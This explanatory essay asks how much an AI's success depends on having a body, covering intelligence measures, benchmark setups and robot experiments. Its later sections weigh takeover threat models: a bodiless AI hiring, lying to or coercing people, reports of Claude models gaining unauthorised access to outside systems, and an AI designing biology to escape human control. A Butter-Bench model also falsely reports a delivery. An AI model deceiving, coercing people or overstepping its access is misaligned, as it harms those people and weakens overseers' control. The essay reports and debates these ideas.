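It makes sense to divide success into shares when its causes work independently. If two castaways gather nuts in different parts of the forest, we can count what each brings back. Shares also make sense when changing one factor adds the same amount whatever the others are. If the scores in the table were 1, 2, 9 and 10, a human mind would add 1 in either body and a human body would add 8 with either mind. The mind's share of the gap would then be one ninth, whether we changed the mind or the body first.

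Sometimes a factor multiplies success instead of adding to it. Suppose a chimpanzee scored 1, a human mind in a chimpanzee's body 2, a chimpanzee's mind in a human body 5, and a human 10. A human mind would then double success in either body, and a human body would multiply it by five for either mind, so we could describe each contribution as a ratio. This does not work for the original table, where a human body makes no difference to a chimpanzee's mind but multiplies a human mind's success by five.

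An analysis of variation can also be useful if its conclusions are limited to the group it describes. For fifty castaways in one forest, someone could reasonably ask how much of the difference in survival was associated with knowing the local plants. The answer might help predict how a similar group would fare in the same forest. But Northcott, extending Lewontin's criticism, argues that the method is poorly suited to measuring how strong or important a cause is, although biologists often use it for that purpose.

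It also makes sense to ask which of several separate causes was at work. If a castaway dies, a doctor could try to find out whether cold or poison killed her. Lewontin distinguishes this kind of question from trying to divide one result among causes that produced it together. And we can always ask what a particular change would do in a particular case. A rescuer who can send a castaway only one item needs to know whether a knife would help her more than a pot, not what share of survival is due to knives.

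### Is any mind general?

Chollet denies that any mind would be useful in almost any body or setting. If a human mind were, it might still deserve special credit. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. In support, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with each counted equally.

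Suppose the problem is to predict the third of three coin flips after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences. Each pair of opening flips can be followed by heads or tails, so any rule for predicting the third flip is right in exactly four of the eight, whether or not it looks for patterns in the first two.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed that anyone would use it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky argued that the inference fails because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and in most of them the past is no guide to the future. The real world isn't like that, so people can do well across a wide range of real problems without doing well across all imaginable ones.

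His example is again Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, that is (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6. Someone who thought every sequence of flips equally likely would still say 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row.

Over all 32 possible sequences of five flips, Laplace's rule predicts the last flip no better than guessing, because four heads and then a tail is weighted the same as five heads. But the rule does well with any coin that has a steady bias toward either side, and it does little harm with a fair coin. After 510 heads in 1,000 flips, for instance, it gives the probability of heads as 511/1,002, or 0.51.

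Yudkowsky uses such cases to put methods in a rough order of generality. The rule that always gives 0.73 ranks lowest, because it suits only one coin. Laplace's rule comes next, but if a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule only settles on a probability of one third for heads. A person ranks higher, because they notice the pattern and soon predict every flip. Solomonoff induction ranks highest. It is an ideal method that covers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight, but it would need more computation than any real machine could do.

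This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. Chollet could still be right that minds are more specialised than they seem, but he would need evidence about the problems that real minds face. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, also describes the theorem as uninteresting as it stands, but raises the possibility that a generalist might be much weaker than a specialist in practice. In its example, an agent has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and its power is the product of its three scores. An agent that scores 10 in each has a power of 1,000, while one that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both were equally hard to build, the specialist would be the better choice, even though multiplying the scores favours balance.

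Commenters on the post compared general intelligence to general sporting ability. A bad leg makes someone worse at almost every sport, but Olympic athletes in different sports have very different bodies. Similarly, damage to one mental ability might harm performance in nearly every field, while the greatest success in a particular field might require an unusual combination of strengths.

### People on the Moon

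Yudkowsky illustrates human generality with the example that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. He argues that human reasoning works on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth. Electrons have the same charge there, and what people learned from past experience remains true. He is right about reasoning, but people also need breathable air to survive on the Moon.

Without a spacesuit, an astronaut would lose consciousness in about fifteen seconds and die within minutes. The suit supplies oxygen and pressure and keeps the body's temperature within safe limits, so the astronaut carries a small part of the Earth's environment. At its peak, the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people. Twelve of them walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and none could have built the rocket, or even the suit, alone. The example is better evidence of what human organisations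 can do than of the abilities of a single human mind.

A chimpanzee called Ham flew into space in January 1961, ten weeks before any human. He pulled levers as people had trained him to do, inside a capsule they had built. The capsule kept him alive, as capsules do for human astronauts, but no number of chimpanzees could have designed it. The human mind was indispensable to the Moon landings, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but it would do almost nothing to help an unprotected person survive on the Moon's surface.

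### Legg and Hutter's measure

If "general" means successful in many environments, we might try to measure an agent's generality by adding up its success in all of them. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent sends signals called actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards from it. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is to guess one head every time.

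Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well at chess and at nothing else.

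The formula requires a fixed list of possible observations and actions, such as "left", "right", "up" and "down". The agent is only the rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. The effect of an action, such as closing a hand with a long thumb or a short one, is part of the environment, so the body is not part of the agent. Legg and Hutter treat this as a strength because one formula can apply to systems with any kind of sensors or limbs, but it also means that the score does not measure how much a hand contributes to success.

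In these terms, the surgeon has not changed the engineer. Her brain chooses actions by the same rule, and her score is unchanged because it already covers every environment, including a chimpanzee's body in a forest. So although the definition refers to achieving goals, the measure is closer to cognitive ability than to effectiveness. The comparison works only if the same list of actions suits both bodies. That is roughly true of a human and a chimpanzee, but for an octopus someone would first have to decide which human actions correspond to the movements of eight arms.

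Legg and Hutter themselves give an example in which the intelligent choice fails. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible person would say yes again, but the thirteenth time you say yes, he shoots you. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Burke and Wills were in a similar position when they kept eating nardoo, which had satisfied their hunger every time.

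The measure would be useless for predicting how long the engineer will live. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A forest with leopards and fruit trees would surely need far more than 100 bits, so the difference between thriving and dying there would change her score by less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the original measure is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. One reason is that no program can calculate K for every environment.

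The weights also depend on the computer language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter say that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, and a language with a one-word command for "forest" would give the forest a large weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial".

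### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They conclude that reducing general intelligence to a single number requires arbitrary decisions, because there are very many goals and environments and no correct way to sort or weight them. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, equally plausible model gives it a very different score.

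Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "familiar intelligence" for minds that work like ours, and "strange intelligence" for minds with a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They expect AI systems to be strange, combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. For example, a program that identifies objects in pictures can fail when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to see. They compare such mistakes to people falling for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

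Humans are also less general than they think. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list places where almost all our plans would fail at once, including the deep sea, the middle of the sky and the centre of a star. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that humanity has reached the deep sea and the sky by building submarines and aircraft, but that doesn't help a person who arrives in either place with nothing.

We can sometimes compare two minds without measuring them on a scale. If one does at least as well as the other in every body and setting that interests us, we don't need to decide how much weight each body or setting deserves. In the invented table, the human mind passes this test because it scores higher in both bodies, but it might not pass in a real forest. A human brain needs much more food than a chimpanzee's, and a newborn human brain among wild chimpanzees could learn only what they were able to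 show it. Unless it found a way to get the extra food, the chimpanzee's body would do better with a chimpanzee's brain.

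## What do the cases show about AI systems without bodies?

The engineer always has a body, whether a chimpanzee's or her own. An AI program runs on computers in a data centre and usually has no hands, legs or mouth. Writers on AI disagree about how much this would limit a program more intelligent than any person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that lacking a body would limit an AI very little. In *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay, he describes early humans as they might have looked to someone who had watched other animals evolve claws, shells and venom. Their fingers were too weak to cut stone and far too big to handle DNA. Their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal, and the environment contained no ready-made steel blades. The observer would not have expected their descendants to build nuclear weapons or edit genes. Yudkowsky then asks why an AI should need a robot body to do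 anything interesting over the internet. He points out that human minds invented guns and money, in reply to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun or ask where an AI would get money.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Early humans had no steel, but they had hands that could knock a sharp flake off a stone, and they could feed themselves while they worked out what to do next. Getting from the first flakes to nuclear weapons took more than two million years and a great many people. A program on a computer with no outside connection could not take even the first step. An internet connection might make that step possible, because people and machines at the other end can do what the program cannot.

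### Hawking's cat

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues against the fear of AI far more intelligent than people. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking may understand the cat very well, but if it doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. Cegłowski expects readers to call this unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI would start in the same position, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

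Cegłowski's next example is Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be using his strength rather than his intellect, and he might still fail. Cegłowski adds that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out emus, which scattered.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI that needed to catch a cat could hire someone online to do it. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, send email, employ people and rent more computers. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, threats and offers of pay sent as text. As for the emus, repeated contests favour the side that learns more. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control.

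Both sides accept that an AI without a body would have to act through something else, but they disagree about how well that would work. Cegłowski doubts that a very different mind could think like a human any better than we can think like a cat, while MIRI expects such an AI to manage people much as an employer does.

The real Hawking would presumably have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier, which supports MIRI's argument. But the assistant would have agreed because the request was harmless and came from someone they knew. Although language makes people easier to persuade, a stranger who gets a suspicious request can refuse it and, unlike a cat, can use language to warn other people and organise against whoever made it.

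In the conversation that Baumann published, Lukas Gloor says that what a superintelligence could achieve depends on the period. He thinks that in the Stone Age it would most likely achieve nothing special, because it might run out of electricity before it could influence anything. Today it would have a much better chance, since it could reach more tools. In a hundred years its chance might be better still, unless people protect their tools from it.

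Gloor's example takes away electrical power and tools at the same time. If the machine had a solar panel, a microphone and a loudspeaker, and a band of hunters camped beside it, it might learn their language and tell them how to smelt copper. It could then act through them, but only while they were within earshot and willing to listen, and only as fast as they could dig ore.

Baumann thinks an AI's power would depend on its access to the tools and knowledge that people have built up. He finds such access plausible for anything written on Wikipedia, but less plausible for unwritten know-how or tools that require a body. He adds that an AI might find ways to coerce people into doing what it can't do itself.

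### Acting through other people

People with severe paralysis can often reason as well as ever, and their cases show how much a mind can do through other people. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move little except his left eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet to him, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the letter he wanted. He dictated a memoir this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), at an average of about two minutes a word. Hawking lost his voice in 1985 and afterwards spoke through a computer, which in his last years he controlled by twitching a cheek muscle.

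Neither man could have done this without the people around him. Nurses kept them alive. Engineers built Hawking's equipment, and somebody had to set it up each day. Bauby's assistant had to share his language, sit with him for hours and write down what he meant, even if she would have put it differently.

Someone also has to notice that there is a mind to help. Doctors sometimes take weeks or months to realise that a locked-in patient is conscious, and relatives are often the first to see it. Until then, the patient can think but achieve almost nothing. Once someone understands the patient's first blink, the patient can achieve far more with the same cognitive ability.

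People help a paralysed person out of affection or duty, or because it is their job. No one has these reasons to help an AI, but it can write to thousands of people in the time Bauby needed to dictate one word, and it can offer to pay them or lie about who is asking.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has tried a harmless version of this by having Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude could set prices and order stock, but it needed people to do the physical work. In the first trial, customers talked it into so many discounts that the shop lost money. MIRI emphasises in its reply how easily an AI could persuade people, but people can also persuade the AI in the same conversation.

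An AI can also act through software that people already use. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. People doing this kind of work also act mostly through a keyboard and screen, and make little other use of their bodies.

### One model, two memories

François Chollet, who imagined the human brain in an octopus, also created the first in a series of tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what their moves do and how to win. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in one software setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

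The setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it retains whatever notes it writes as it plays. In the other, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score with its own notes | Score with its reasoning kept |
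|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score varied by 45 points across effort settings when it had only its notes, but by about three when it kept its reasoning, though scores so close to 100% have little room to differ. Someone who saw only the notes-only scores might have concluded that Astra could not work out many of the games.

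OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. The setup discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

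This is like the transplant case in that the same trained model did much better or worse depending on its setup. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard setup is also a little like an unfamiliar body. But a chimpanzee's body would change the engineer's hands and leave her memory intact, while the standard setup restricts the model's memory without changing the moves it can make or the kind of information it receives about the games. The closer comparison is with Otto, who has to rely on what he wrote in his notebook. Because learning from experience requires memory, the two scores may reflect a difference in cognitive ability as well as in the means of using it.

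ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. This is more like giving the engineer a workshop. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers did not have even a scratch pad.

About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. With its reasoning kept and effort set to maximum, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim this makes Astra as general as a person, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is messier.

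### Language models with wheels and legs

Nobody can test a human mind in a chimpanzee's body, but researchers can come closer to that test by having a person and an AI take turns operating the same remote-controlled robot.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) ran *Butter-Bench* at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs. Six language models controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser sensor to help deliver butter in an office. They chose actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending someone a message. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

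The people succeeded 95% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time and the worst 7%. Each model made only 30 attempts, and the best model succeeded just once more than the second best, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between people and models is much too large for that. The robot's body can't explain the gap either, because people and models used the same robot. Nor can the controls easily explain it, because the researchers designed them for language models and the people took longer to finish.

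The people's main advantage was probably a lifetime of moving around buildings and dealing with others. In one task, the person due to receive the butter had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot's controller had to notice this and ask where they were. All the human attempts succeeded and all the models' attempts failed. In another task, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed that they had taken the butter, but one model announced the delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later.

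Some of the mistakes concerned the robot's body. A model tried to drive down a flight of stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Another refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions had described what sort of machine it was. The engineer would also begin with wrong assumptions about her body, but she could correct them by feeling her limbs move. These models had to rely mainly on instructions and photographs.

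Extra training for robotics did not seem to help. A version of Gemini that Google had adapted for robotics scored 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training does not improve practical intelligence, but the comparison is loose. Google did not say which Gemini model it had adapted, and the adapted version's speed suggests that the model was smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have done much better at some robot tasks. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who were not robotics experts tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. The team of four that could use Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team of four without it finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

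Claude could not do the tasks alone at that time, because it got stuck at connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the totals were:

| Who did the tasks | Total time |
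|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These tasks consisted largely of programming, such as reading the robot's sensors and writing software to steer it. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a hand-held controller had fetched it after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. Ilie and colleagues did not test control of individual joints. They think current models could probably learn to fetch with more time and supporting software. A researcher with more experience of robots did program the robot to fetch the ball.

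### Where the comparison with the engineer fails

Like the engineer, an AI needs some means of acting, and for both, intelligence and the means to act make each other more useful. But an AI differs from her in ways that could make lacking a body matter much less.

A company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, whereas most of what the engineer knows would die with her. Cegłowski argues that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. MIRI replies that a data centre could run a mind like Einstein's on every machine, and that a discovery by one could quickly reach all the others.

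Copies of an AI would help with slow experiments. A lone castaway on the desert island would need 18 weeks to test six ways of preparing a plant one after another. Copying an AI would not give it hands, but if six copies each had the means to run one trial, they could finish in three weeks. A thousand copies would take just as long, because the poison would still need three weeks to show its effects. Copies may also share the same faults. Two castaways can look after each other because they are seldom ill on the same day, but a second copy can't help with problems that both copies fail at.

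An AI can also learn from many bodies, while a human brain grows up with one. In a reply to Chollet published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines a program that practises for three days on randomly generated bodies and can then quickly learn any body of that kind. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to master an octopus's body. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) have begun to test one mind in several bodies by giving language models control of a robotic arm, a real robot dog, and a simulated quadruped and humanoid. Researchers can make a table of how an AI performs in different bodies, though Lewontin thought nobody could make a comparable table for complex human traits.

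Training on robots makes a large difference when the task involves handling objects. The roboticist Holson set 15 household challenges, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. By the company's own figures, its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model that could interpret images and language but lacked the company's large-scale training on robots completed none of the tasks, even after some practice on them.

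A success rate of 52% is also low for a job with several steps. If a job required five such tasks in a row and each attempt was independent, the robot would finish it about 4% of the time. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still fail easily in ordinary use.

The last difference is the setting, since the engineer wakes in a forest where almost nothing was made for her, while an AI enters a world full of tools, many of which computers can already control. AI agents have affected real systems through network access alone. Anthropic, for example, reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This is strong evidence that a program without a body can do more than talk.

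Such a program still needs people to supply electricity, chips and repairs. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could escape most of this dependence by designing its own biological machinery. But unless it already controlled a laboratory, it would have to get someone to make the first molecules. Until then, the people who run the data centre can stop it, much as Bauby's assistant could have stopped his book by no longer taking dictation.
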